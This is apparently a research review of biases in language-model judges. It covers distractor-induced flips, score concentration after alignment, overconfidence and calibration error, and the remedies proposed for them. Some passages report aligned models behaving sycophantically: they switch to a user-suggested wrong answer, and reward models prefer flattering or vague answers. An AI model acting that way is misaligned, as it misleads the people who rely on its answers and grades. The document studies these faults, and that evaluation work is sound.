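Research on speech judges gives the clearest evidence that a judge can detect a difference that its scores don't reflect. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta et al., 2026) tested six models that grade speech quality on recordings altered in controlled ways. When the only change was a 6-decibel increase in volume, all five judges that could compare clips leaned towards the louder one. Yet one of the five, SQ-LLM, gave both versions identical scores when it scored them separately. Adding a second of silence to each end of a clip barely changed the score from another judge, UniSRM, but in direct comparison it preferred the padded clip only 6.9% of the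 time, with ties counted as half.

Some of the 35% may also be unrelated to distractors. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI judges compare the same 29 pairs of strong answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. The order of the answers varied at random, so position bias probably explains part of this. The judges still often picked a winner, though their average scores for the two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10.

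That 13.6% can't simply be subtracted from the 35%, because Tripathi and colleagues read the judges' probabilities and averaged over both orders, which removes much of this noise. Their experiment lacks a neutral rewrite, which would reword the losing answer without adding a distractor and show how many flips come from rewriting alone. OpenAI's o3-mini did the rewriting for MT-Bench, and its version of an answer by LLaMA-13B might be better written than the original even without the added assertiveness.

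### Robustness or low sensitivity

A low flip rate is good only if the scores still reflect real differences in quality. If every answer scored 6, the flip rate would be zero but the scores would measure nothing. Tests therefore need to include real faults as well as distractors.

Tripathi and colleagues ran such a test on the formatting tasks, pairing an answer that followed all three rules with one that broke one, two or three of them. Without a distractor, the two larger judges usually ranked the compliant answer higher under both pairwise and absolute scoring, especially when the other answer broke several rules. The researchers then made the faulty answer assertive. Pairwise accuracy fell sharply when that answer broke one or two rules, while absolute accuracy held steady.

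Low sensitivity alone can't explain that result, because an insensitive scale would have given the two answers the same score rather than ranking the compliant answer higher. Absolute scoring was more robust, at least for this task.

But a broken formatting rule is an obvious fault, and the prompt told the judge to look for it, so the result may not extend to subtler differences, such as whether a legal memo explains the consequences of a missed deadline. One of the paper's examples raises doubts even about formatting. The task forbids the words "yes" and "no", and the assertive answer begins by calling the Arctic "no place for the faint of heart". That makes it less compliant than the original answer, though the paper presents the two as equally compliant. A judge that gave them the same score would have missed a broken rule, and the tie would have counted as correct. This one example doesn't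 show how common the problem is.

Absolute scores can also miss real differences. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge gave both answers the same score in 67% of same-prompt pairs. Pairwise judging on 7,000 matched pairs recovered some of the lost information. Pairwise accuracy was 66.3% when the quality gap was small and 94.1% when it was large.

A fuller test would record unrounded scores for four versions of each answer: a neutral rewrite, one with a small fault, one with the distractor, and one with both. If the fault lowers the score by a and the distractor raises it by b, the useful measure is b/a, the distractor's effect relative to the fault's. A robust format lowers this ratio, while one that only compresses the scale leaves it unchanged because both effects shrink by the same proportion.

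### Style in the preference data

The four judges in the flip experiment were all instruction-tuned. Tripathi and colleagues tested no base models, so their figures show that aligned judges are biased but not whether alignment causes the bias. Alignment could plausibly contribute through the style of the answers that people chose in the preference data.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had already found that in 14 preference datasets, chosen answers were generally longer than rejected ones. As with the legal memos, this couldn't show whether people chose the longer answers for their length or their content.

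*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used controlled pairs to isolate five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A model rewrote an answer to strengthen one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both answers in a pair were therefore rewrites, which provides much of the control missing from the flip experiment. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and their majority verdict was the standard.

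The researchers tested four reward models and three chatbots as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Across the five features, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with about half for random choices. The 39.4% figure seems to describe the reward models, since the researchers also used it as the baseline for the correction they later applied to them.

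Conflict with the human majority was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for list structure, because people liked lists too. The chatbots preferred the sycophantic answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about half. Some conflicts may be less serious than the figures suggest, because people could declare a tie, which counted as not preferring the altered answer. A model that chose the altered answer could therefore conflict with the majority where people saw no difference.

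These reward models had strong biases even though they score each answer separately, which counts against the idea that absolute scoring is protected by judging answers in isolation. The rounding explanation fits better, because the models' scores are unrounded and the experiment counted any positive difference as a preference. The comparison isn't clean, though, because these reward models learned from pairwise choices and work differently from a chatbot prompted for a score from 1 to 7.

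To find the source of the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the Skywork collection, which was used to train all four reward models. When only one of two answers used list structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the controlled pairs, the features correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The researchers suggest that training amplifies small patterns in the data. That may be right, but 54.4% is a slight imbalance to explain so much disagreement over jargon.

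Their attempted correction is stronger evidence, because they changed the data and measured the result. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary examples, so that the models would learn to reject answers with the feature.

Average conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Conflict dropped by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had initially chosen structured answers about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often, so pushing them further from those features overcorrected. Their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

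This before-and-after comparison shows that preference data can change a reward model's biases. It doesn't show that the original preference data created those biases, because it includes no measurements of the models from before their Skywork training. It also doesn't show that chatbots used as judges acquire their biases in the same way.

Length bias varies among aligned judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges preferred answers with added filler, GPT-4o was roughly neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version. If alignment causes length bias, the direction of the bias must depend on the particular model or training data.

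People don't always show the pattern found in language models. According to *Peering Through Preferences*, human annotators rated denser answers higher but favoured accuracy when they compared answers in pairs. Their absolute scores seem to have been more superficial than their pairwise judgements.

### Better ordering and easier distraction

The flip experiment seems to conflict with the legal study, where comparison did better than the rubrics. Both results make sense if comparison is more sensitive to small differences, whether or not they are relevant.

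The earlier rounding model shows how this could work. Suppose one answer is truly 0.5 points better, and a distractor adds 0.2 points to the judge's impression of the worse one. The better answer still leads by 0.3. A comparison always gets the order right, while whole-number scores get it right in 30% of cases and tie in the rest. If the better answer's true lead is only 0.1, the same distractor puts it 0.1 behind. The comparison is then always wrong, while the scores are wrong in 10% of cases and tie in the rest.

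So pairwise comparison should work well when answers differ much more in quality than in style, and badly when they are close in quality but one has a more appealing style. A distracting feature can even improve the ranking if it correlates with quality, as length did in the legal documents. That benefit disappears once developers or a training process optimise for the feature itself.

Comparison may also order items no better than absolute scoring in some tasks. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) measured both against human scores for academic papers. Comparison's advantage disappeared after a recalibration that used each method's own base rate. The absolute judge had mainly put papers at the wrong points on the scale rather than in the wrong order.

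*The Comparative Trap* proposes PRePair, a compromise that adds separate reasoning about each answer to a pairwise judgement. PRePair reduced the biased preferences and improved results on LLMBar, a benchmark designed to mislead judges. It also outperformed absolute scoring on MT-Bench.

Tripathi and colleagues left grading on several dimensions to future work, so their 9% doesn't apply directly to rubrics. A yes-or-no criterion is coarser than a seven-point scale, and a small distractor should change the verdict only when the answer is close to the threshold. A consistent bias would still add up across criteria. If assertive wording has a 5% chance of turning "not met" into "met" on each of 20 unmet criteria, the answer will gain one extra criterion on average. That could change the order of two answers with close scores, even though the bias would be hard to see in any single criterion.

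## Numerical scores before and after alignment

In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared base and aligned models to find out whether alignment itself causes score concentration, a judge's overuse of one or a few scores regardless of the text's quality. The models graded each text with a single number. On a scale from 0 to 9, the aligned models' scores clustered heavily around 8, but the size of the effect varied a great deal between models and tasks. In most cases, the aligned model still graded better than its base model.

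### Four model pairs and three grading tasks

The study compares four base models with their aligned versions: Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. All are small by current standards and date from 2023 and 2024. They graded three kinds of material that people had already scored:

- machine translations in seven language pairs, with 1,000 translations each
- grammar corrections in one English and two Japanese datasets, with about 3,500 corrections each
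- the difficulty of a word in its sentence, in nine languages, with 445 to 600 words each

Sato and colleagues prompted each model ten times per text for a number from 0 to 9 with no explanation. They discarded outputs that weren't numbers, moved numbers outside the range to the nearest end (so 85 became 9), then averaged the scores.

They measured concentration by excess kurtosis:

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(X-\mu)^4\big]}{\sigma^4} - 3$$

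Here X is a score, μ the mean score and σ the standard deviation. Kurtosis is 0 for a bell curve, negative for flat or two-peaked distributions, and very large when almost all scores are close together and a few are far away. The researchers measured accuracy by Pearson's correlation between the model's scores and the human ones.

### An uneven effect

The most extreme case is Gemma on English–German translation. Alignment raised its kurtosis from 0.27 to 128.17, and its correlation with the human scores fell from 0.33 to 0.08, which makes the aligned judge close to useless for this task. Mistral's kurtosis on the same translations rose from 0.41 to 52.92, but its correlation improved from 0.11 to 0.20.

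Kurtosis rose in 57 of the 76 combinations of model and dataset, and correlation rose in 65. The first three numeric columns below show the number of datasets on which kurtosis rose.

| Model | Translation | Grammar | Word difficulty | Correlation rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 7 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 8 of 9 | 14 of 19 |
| Mistral | 5 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 | 17 of 19 |
| Llama 3 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 8 of 9 | 16 of 19 |
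| Qwen2 | 1 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 9 | 18 of 19 |
| All | 15 of 28 | 12 of 12 | 30 of 36 | 65 of 76 |

In translation, kurtosis rose only slightly more often than it fell, and Gemma and Mistral account for 12 of the 15 rises. Qwen's only rise was on English–German, for which the paper gives two values, 21.05 in its main table and 4.21 in the tables on remedies. The 21.05 is probably a copying error, because it is also Llama's value one line above. Both values are above the 0.53 of Qwen's base model.

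Some of the falls in kurtosis look like improvements. The human scores for Estonian–English translations have a kurtosis of −1.24. Llama's fell from 0.98 to −1.09, much closer to the human figure, and its correlation rose from 0.55 to 0.66.

Correlation fell in only nine cases. Four were Gemma's results on the translation language pairs where its kurtosis ended highest, at 9.7 or more. In Gemma's other three language pairs, kurtosis ended below 3 and correlation rose. This pattern fits the idea that concentration damages grading. Another three of the nine cases were Llama's, which got worse on every grammar dataset. Its largest drop in correlation was on the English one, from 0.32 to 0.18.

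Sato and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.60 between kurtosis and accuracy in both translation and grammar. They suggest that someone without human scores could use kurtosis to choose a judge, but this seems risky. Gemma and Mistral have the highest kurtosis in translation and usually the lowest accuracy, but they may be weaker judges for other reasons. Choosing by kurtosis alone would also often select a base model, although base models usually grade worse.

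Some of the apparent evenness in the base models' scores is probably noise. If a model picked numbers from 0 to 9 at random, its averages over ten tries would form a bell curve with a kurtosis of about −0.1, and many of the base models' kurtosis values are close to that. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that weak instruction-following may have made the base scores partly random. Alignment may therefore have created a preference for 8 or removed noise that was hiding one. Qwen's correlation of 0.74 on Romanian–English translations shows, however, that the base models weren't merely guessing.

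The concentration was also weaker for translations from Nepali and Sinhala than for pairs such as English–German. Sato and colleagues suggest that alignment data contain less of those languages, but they couldn't check this because the developers haven't published the data.

The researchers counted how many of the ten scores for each text matched the most common score in the dataset. In English–German translation, three of the four models gave that score, an 8, slightly more often to more fluent sentences. The researchers interpreted this as stronger bias on fluent text, but a fluent translation may deserve an 8, and the count can't distinguish bias from correct grading.

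### What kurtosis misses

Sato and colleagues chose kurtosis over variance because they wanted to detect crowding around particular values, not just a narrow spread. It does this badly when a judge relies on two scores. If the judge gives one score to a share p of the texts and another to the rest, then

$$\kappa = \frac{1-6p(1-p)}{p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 6$$

whichever two scores they are. Entropy, which measures how evenly the judge uses the available scores, behaves more sensibly. It is $H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of texts with score k.

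| Use of a ten-point scale | Kurtosis | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One score for every text | undefined | 0 |
| Two scores, 99% and 1% | 95.0 | 0.08 |
| Two scores, 95% and 5% | 15.1 | 0.29 |
| Two scores, 79% and 21% | 0.0 | 0.74 |
| Two scores, 50% and 50% | −2.0 | 1.00 |
| All ten scores equally | −1.2 | 3.32 |

If a judge gives 8 to 79% of texts and 7 to the rest, its scores have the same kurtosis as a normal distribution. Measured by kurtosis, scores split evenly between two values look less concentrated than scores spread across the whole scale. In the worst case, where every text gets the same score, the standard deviation is zero and kurtosis can't be calculated.

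High values are also sensitive to small changes in the scores. A judge that gives only two scores reaches 128 if about 8 texts in 1,000 get the rarer score, and 53 if about 17 do. Sato and colleagues worked with averages rather than two fixed scores, so this doesn't describe their data exactly, but the gap between Gemma's 128 and Mistral's 53 may be due to a few outlying translations.

Averaging can also hide a judge's faults. If a judge ignored the text and answered 8 with a probability of 70% and 7 otherwise, its averages over ten tries would mostly fall between 7.4 and 8.0, in a bell shape with a kurtosis of about −0.1. Kurtosis depends only on the shape of the distribution, so it doesn't show that the judge uses only a small part of the scale.

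Some judges do rely on just two scores. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded Thai bar exam essays on a scale with half points, but the 15 scores compared across graders were all either 3.5 or 7.5. Its written justifications were coherent legal analyses, so the problem was in the scores and not obviously in its reading of the essays. Over a larger set of 150 gradings, its mean was 5.03 and the same two scores dominated. If it had used no others, that mean would imply 38% of scores at 7.5, an entropy of 0.96 bits and a kurtosis of −1.8, which would not have revealed the problem.

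The 19 cases in which kurtosis didn't rise can't all count as cases without concentration. Several kurtosis values after alignment are below −1, which could come from either a healthy spread of scores or two clusters. Telling these apart would require the score distributions themselves, and entropy would be a better single measure than kurtosis.

Entropy ignores the distance between scores, so a judge alternating between 7 and 8 gets the same value as one alternating between 0 and 9. Random grading gives the highest entropy. Low entropy is correct if the texts are about equally good, so the human distribution is needed for comparison. Entropy over a dataset also differs from confidence about a single text. A judge can assign every grade with high confidence and still use the whole scale, so overconfidence in multiple-choice answers is a separate problem.

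Other studies of aligned judges suggest that concentration depends on the task. *JudgeSense* (2026) used entropy to check that none of 25 judges always gave the same verdict. On a five-point coherence task, 13 judges used all five scores and 12 used four, although a score counted as used even if a judge gave it only once. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), by contrast, found that ratings fell in a narrow range on both five-point and ten-point scales. On the five-point scale, Llama 70B scored the preferred answer strictly higher than the rejected one in 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 16.9%. At least one rating in five also differed from the score the same judge gave most often to the same answer. When most scores are within a point of each other, a one-point change can create a tie or reverse the order of two answers. These studies include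 no base models, so they can't show the effect of alignment.

### Instruction tuning or preference tuning?

Sato and colleagues compared models before and after the whole of alignment, with no intermediate checkpoints. For one of the four pairs, however, the developers published enough to narrow down the cause. In *Mistral 7B*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) write that they fine-tuned the aligned version on public instruction datasets, without proprietary data or "training tricks". Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1*, which covers the exact version in the study, mentions only public conversation datasets. Neither document describes a preference-tuning stage or expressly rules one out.

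Mistral's kurtosis nevertheless rose on 17 of 19 datasets. If its developers used only supervised instruction tuning, as seems likely, preference tuning can't directly explain the rise. However, public conversation datasets may contain answers written by preference-tuned chatbots, and training on those answers could have passed their tendencies on to Mistral.

A related task provides evidence from each stage of alignment. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked the Llama 3.1 base model and several aligned versions of it for a random whole number from 0 to 10, until each had given 1,500 valid answers. The base model chose 7 slightly more often than other numbers, and the aligned versions chose it far more often. The aligned version with only instruction tuning came closest to an even spread, so the preference for 7 seems to have grown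 sharply with instruction tuning and further with preference tuning.

When the models produced ten numbers at a time, the effect of alignment differed by model size. West and Potts measured how evenly the models used the numbers with the χ² statistic, which is larger when the spread is less even. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 13.9 before alignment, 52.3 after instruction tuning, 100.8 after DPO and 129.1 after the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it was 29.2, 21.8, 22.9 and 18.3 at the same stages. The larger aligned models therefore spread their numbers slightly more evenly than their base model, partly because they avoided repeating a number within a list.

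*From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) tracked fact-checking verdicts through saved training stages and also found that the main change in behaviour appeared with supervised tuning.

The numbers a model favours when choosing at random can differ from the grades it favours as a judge. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measured both preferences in five aligned judges. When asked for random numbers, Llama favoured the highest ones, while Qwen and Mistral favoured 1. When the judges rated the helpfulness of chatbot answers from 0 to 4, four of the five gave most answers a 3, though they had shown little preference for 3 when choosing random numbers. The most common human score was 4. Because the two preferences can differ, the stage results from West and Potts may not carry over to grading.

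### Three remedies

Sato and colleagues tried to reduce the concentration of the aligned models' scores on two datasets where it was strong, English–German translation and English grammar. They judged each method by kurtosis and by correlation with the human scores, and the two measures often gave conflicting results.

The simplest remedy is to raise the temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities before it picks a number. Higher temperatures reduced kurtosis, especially for the most concentrated models, but going above the default didn't improve accuracy. Among the four settings from 0.4 to 1.3, correlation was highest at each model's default, which is 1.0 for Gemma and 0.7 for the others.

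The second remedy, distribution calibration, gives less weight to scores that the judge overuses. If $y_i$ is one of the scores the judge gave a text, $p(y_i)$ is how often the judge uses that score overall and $q(y_i)$ is how often people use it, the corrected score is

$$\hat y = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{q(y_i)}{p(y_i)}$$

Suppose a judge gives a translation eight 8s and two 6s, for a plain average of 7.6. Overall, the judge gives 8s 70% of the time and people give them 30% of the time, while the judge gives 6s 10% of the time and people give them 20% of the time. Dividing the human rate by the judge's rate gives each 8 a weight of 0.43 and each 6 a weight of 2, so the corrected score is 6.9. If all ten scores had been 8, the corrected score would still be 8, because the method can only reweight scores that the judge gave. This may be why Gemma's scores, the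 most concentrated of any judge's, remained so concentrated after the correction.

| Judge | Kurtosis, translation | Correlation, translation | Kurtosis, grammar | Correlation, grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 128.17 → 47.93 | 0.081 → 0.076 | 1.03 → 2.09 | 0.428 → 0.430 |
| Mistral | 52.92 → 3.39 | 0.198 → 0.147 | 8.49 → 0.11 | 0.250 → 0.297 |
| Llama 3 | 21.05 → 11.89 | 0.347 → 0.380 | 3.51 → 0.99 | 0.180 → 0.021 |
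| Qwen2 | 4.21 → 2.70 | 0.375 → 0.377 | 2.20 → 8.16 | 0.369 → 0.353 |

Kurtosis fell in six of the eight tests, but correlation with the human scores rose in only four. Llama's grammar scores are the clearest warning against judging the correction by kurtosis alone. The correction lowered their kurtosis but left them almost unrelated to the human scores.

Asato and colleagues later tested the same correction on their five judges, which are mostly newer versions of the same families. The correction makes a judge use each score as often as people do. The judges graded chatbot answers and news summaries, and scored pairs of sentences for similarity and for relatedness. On average, the correction brought the judges' probabilities closer to the human scores in all four tasks, but the average rank correlation with human scores fell each time, for example from 0.344 to 0.322 for summaries.

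Their own method subtracts the preferences that a model shows when it generates random numbers. It raised the average rank correlation for sentence similarity from 0.619 to 0.715. Most of that gain came from Llama, whose correlation rose from 0.075 to 0.470, while Qwen and Mistral hardly changed. On the helpfulness ratings, the method increased the excess of 3s because it raises the probability of numbers that the model rarely picks at random.

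Changing the score range was the most successful of the three remedies that Sato and colleagues tried. On the grammar task, moving from 0–9 to 1–5 lowered kurtosis for every model and raised correlation for three of the four, including from 0.25 to 0.33 for Mistral and from 0.18 to 0.25 for Llama. But Mistral also reached 0.33 on a 1–100 scale, where its kurtosis was 12.09, compared with 1.95 on the 1–5 scale. This suggests that the shorter scale didn't raise correlation by making scores less concentrated.

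The best range also varied. For English–German translation, Gemma did best with 1–100, while Llama and Qwen did better with 0–9 than with 1–100. Sato and colleagues therefore recommend using some human scores to choose the range for each model and task, and call this a heuristic. In the worst cases, even the best setting didn't restore performance to its level before alignment. Gemma reached 0.14 on the translations, compared with 0.33 for its base model, and Llama reached 0.25 on grammar, compared with 0.32 before alignment.

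### Labels and rankings

Sato and colleagues tested only numerical scores, leaving open whether alignment has a similar effect on verbal labels and rankings. *Effect of Alignment on Non-Numeric LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* is meant to fill this gap, but it uses simulated judges instead of language models. Its anonymous authors wrote a program that generates verdicts for three judges, one for each stage of training, and set the faults of each by hand. In pairwise comparisons, for example, the program declares a tie regardless of the answers 5% of the time for the base judge, 10% for the instruction-tuned judge and 22% for the preference-tuned one. In rankings, it swaps neighbouring items more often for the preference-tuned judge than for the instruction-tuned one. The paper reports that preference tuning raises the share of ties from 32.0% to 39.7% and lowers the rank correlation from 0.419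 to 0.232, and counts this as confirming its hypotheses. But these results follow from the chosen settings. If the tie rates of the base and preference-tuned judges had been swapped, the same program would have shown that alignment makes judges more decisive. The simulation can show how much a given rate of spurious ties would distort an evaluation, but not whether alignment produces any. The authors call validation with real models an essential next step.

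## Labelled options before and after alignment

Forced-choice judges pick one option from a short set, and many rubric judges do the same when they choose a level. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studies position bias in this kind of rubric grading. Both tasks resemble a multiple-choice exam, where alignment tends to make models slightly more accurate and far too confident in their answers. It is less clear whether alignment has the same effect on judges, because most tests of judges leave out the base model.

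### Measuring calibration

When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each letter, and the probability of the letter it picks serves as its confidence. A well-calibrated model gets about 80% of questions right when its confidence is 80%. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

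$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, acc is the share of correct answers in the bin and conf is the average confidence.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence is 90%, but it gets only 42 right, or 70%. On the other 40 its confidence is 60% and it gets 24 right, which is also 60%. The error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

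A low calibration error doesn't make a model's confidence useful. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can bring its ECE close to zero by always reporting its overall accuracy. If the model in the example reported 66% confidence on every question, its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone tell its good answers from its bad ones.

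### Six models on the same exam

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six pairs of base and aligned models on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. Each aligned model answered the questions twice, first with the same plain prompt as its base model and then with a prompt in its chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's.

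| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, aligned | ECE, base | ECE, aligned | ECE, aligned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 68.8% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 78.6% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 69.8% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 82.1% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 57.0% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
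| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.4% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Mean | 68.1% | 71.8% | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

The paper reports that accuracy rose by 3.7% and calibration error by 13.1%. The averages show that both figures are percentage points, and that calibration error roughly tripled. The chat template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of error, so most of the increase in calibration error appears without it. The paper uses "instruction tuning" for everything the developers did after pretraining, so these figures can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference tuning.

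Gemma 3 4B is the extreme case. With its template it gets 58.1% of the questions right and has an error of 42.1 points, and the two add up to about 100. Its confidence must therefore be close to 100% on nearly every question, whether its answer is right or wrong. (The paper describes counting the probabilities of all four options, but some of its error figures are too large for that and fit the usual calculation on the chosen option.)

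Another of the paper's tests is closer to grading, since it is much like a pass or fail on a single criterion. The researchers showed a model one of the four options as a proposed answer, asked whether it was correct, and took the probability of "true" as the model's confidence. The mean calibration error was 0.096 for the base models, 0.272 for the aligned models with the plain prompt, and 0.288 with the template. With the plain prompt, the error was higher after alignment in all six pairs. Only one in four proposed answers was correct, so a model that always answered "true" with complete certainty would have an error of 0.75. Gemma 3 4B reached 0.655 with its template, which suggests that it accepted most of the wrong answers too.

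Aligned models were also more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own earlier reply rather than as part of the user's message. The gap averaged 15.8 points across the six models on the true-or-false question, and 7.6 points for GPT-5.2. The comparison included no base models, so it doesn't show that alignment caused this bias. Judges usually read the answers inside the user's message, so the bias should mostly not affect them, but it would affect a chatbot that grades its own last reply.

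### Which stage does the damage?

A base model can seem unsure of its answer when it is really unsure how to reply. Suppose it has a 10% chance of starting its reply with a letter and, when it does, a 70% chance that the letter is A. The overall probability of "A" is only 7%. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, separate the two parts:

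$$p(\text{answer}) = p(\text{answer} \mid \text{format}) \times p(\text{format})$$

The 10% reflects uncertainty about the format, and the 70% uncertainty about the answer. Five solved examples in the prompt made the base models more likely to reply with a letter, and their confidence then matched their accuracy well. The same examples barely improved the calibration of Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat, the aligned versions in the study, because these models already replied with a letter and were overconfident about which answer was correct.

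He and colleagues then trained Llama 7B on a very easy task, picking which of four options matched a given word. Some versions learned only the format, such as preferring "(A)" to "It's (A)", while others learned which letter to choose. Training on format left the model's calibration on MMLU close to that of the base model given solved examples. Training on the choice of letter made the model overconfident on MMLU, although the task was unrelated to MMLU's subjects, and DPO on letters harmed calibration most. This is good causal evidence that rewarding correct choices on one task can inflate confidence on another, though it comes from one small model and an artificial task.

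The evidence on real training stages is mixed. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-7B with instruction tuning and then RLHF. Instruction tuning worsened calibration, and in almost every version longer training worsened it further. Examples generated by an OpenAI model worsened it more than conversations written by volunteers, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the generated text being less varied. RLHF did not significantly change calibration after that.

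He and colleagues found a different pattern when they tracked two publicly available models through their training stages. In AlpacaFarm, which also starts from Llama 7B and uses the same reinforcement learning algorithm, confidence rose throughout. In Zephyr, which starts from Mistral 7B, confidence stayed level during instruction tuning and jumped with DPO.

Part of the conflict may arise because Zhu and colleagues ran RLHF with LoRA to save computing power. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones. Their own results show that it limits the damage from instruction tuning, so it probably also limited the effect of RLHF. The finding that RLHF adds little therefore seems weaker than the finding that instruction tuning can do harm. Neither study rules out that the damaging stage differs between training recipes.

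### What overconfidence would do to a judge

These results all come from question answering, so applying them to judging is an inference. Suppose a pairwise judge answers "A" with probability σ(z), where z measures its preference for A over B, and alignment multiplies z by 5. A 55% preference becomes 73%, and a 60% preference becomes 88%. Preferences of 70% and 90% both become about 99% or higher. Near-ties turn into firm verdicts, and clear wins become hard to distinguish from overwhelming ones.

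Stretching z never changes which answer the judge prefers. If alignment did nothing else, a leaderboard that counts only the chosen letters would stay the same. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that a miscalibrated judge biases rankings and win rates, but their paper has no experiments. Inflated confidence alone would not cause this bias. Either the ranking must use the probabilities, or alignment must also change some of the choices.

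Many evaluations do use the probabilities. A developer might count any preference below 60% as a tie, or send those pairs to a person. After the stretch, the 55% pair would no longer qualify. Overconfidence can also distort averages across judges. If two well-calibrated judges each give A a 60% probability and an overconfident third gives it 5%, the average is 42%, and B wins although two of the three judges preferred A.

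A uniform stretch is easy to undo with a higher temperature, which divides z by a constant. He and colleagues chose the temperature that brought an aligned model's probabilities closest to those of its base model, using five examples per task. On Llama-2-Chat 70B, this was the only method they tried that improved calibration on every task. Using this method on a judge requires access to its base model, which the makers of most commercial judges don't provide. Checking the result also requires pairs with a known correct verdict. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and OLMo 3, so published figures don't help either.

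### Hints that change the letter

Alignment may change which options a model chooses as well as its confidence in them. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions. One cue was a remark that the user thought the answer was C, and another was a fake earlier turn in which the assistant had given a wrong answer. They counted a flip when a model answered correctly without the cue but switched to the suggested letter with it.

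Across seven kinds of cue, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B flipped 11 times and the aligned version about 5,950 times. The base versions of Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2 flipped 1% to 4% as often as their aligned versions. Qwen2.5 flipped more often before alignment (5,580 times) than after (about 3,680).

These figures are counts rather than rates. A question can count as a flip only if the model gets it right without the cue, so a weaker model has fewer chances to flip. A base model that gave the same letter whatever the prompt would also have no flips, but that would not show resistance to flattery. Still, the gap between 11 and 5,950 flips is hard to explain by accuracy alone.

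Gupta and colleagues suggest an explanation for the odd Qwen result, though they couldn't test it. Qwen's developers used earlier aligned Qwen models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. If this explains the result, a model released as "base" can already show effects of alignment, and comparing it with its aligned version will understate those effects. The same problem could affect any recent base model trained partly on chatbot output.

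The study left out its source benchmark's position-bias test, the only one that uses a judging format, because it didn't fit the multiple-choice design. So the results are again evidence about answering questions rather than judging answers, although a judge could be given a very similar hint, such as "most people prefer the second answer."

OLMo 3 allows a finer comparison because its developers released checkpoints from each training stage. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) used them to find where a bias towards harmless options begins. In the 32-billion-parameter Instruct version, the bias stayed flat through instruction tuning and rose sharply at DPO. In the Think version, which went through the same sequence of stages, it stayed near the base level throughout. The preference data for Instruct compare chat responses, while those for Think compare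 stronger and weaker reasoning. The paper suggests that the bias depends on the content of the preference data rather than on DPO itself. The test doesn't involve grading, but its result could help explain why Zephyr and LLaMA-7B got worse at different stages.

### Real judges before and after alignment

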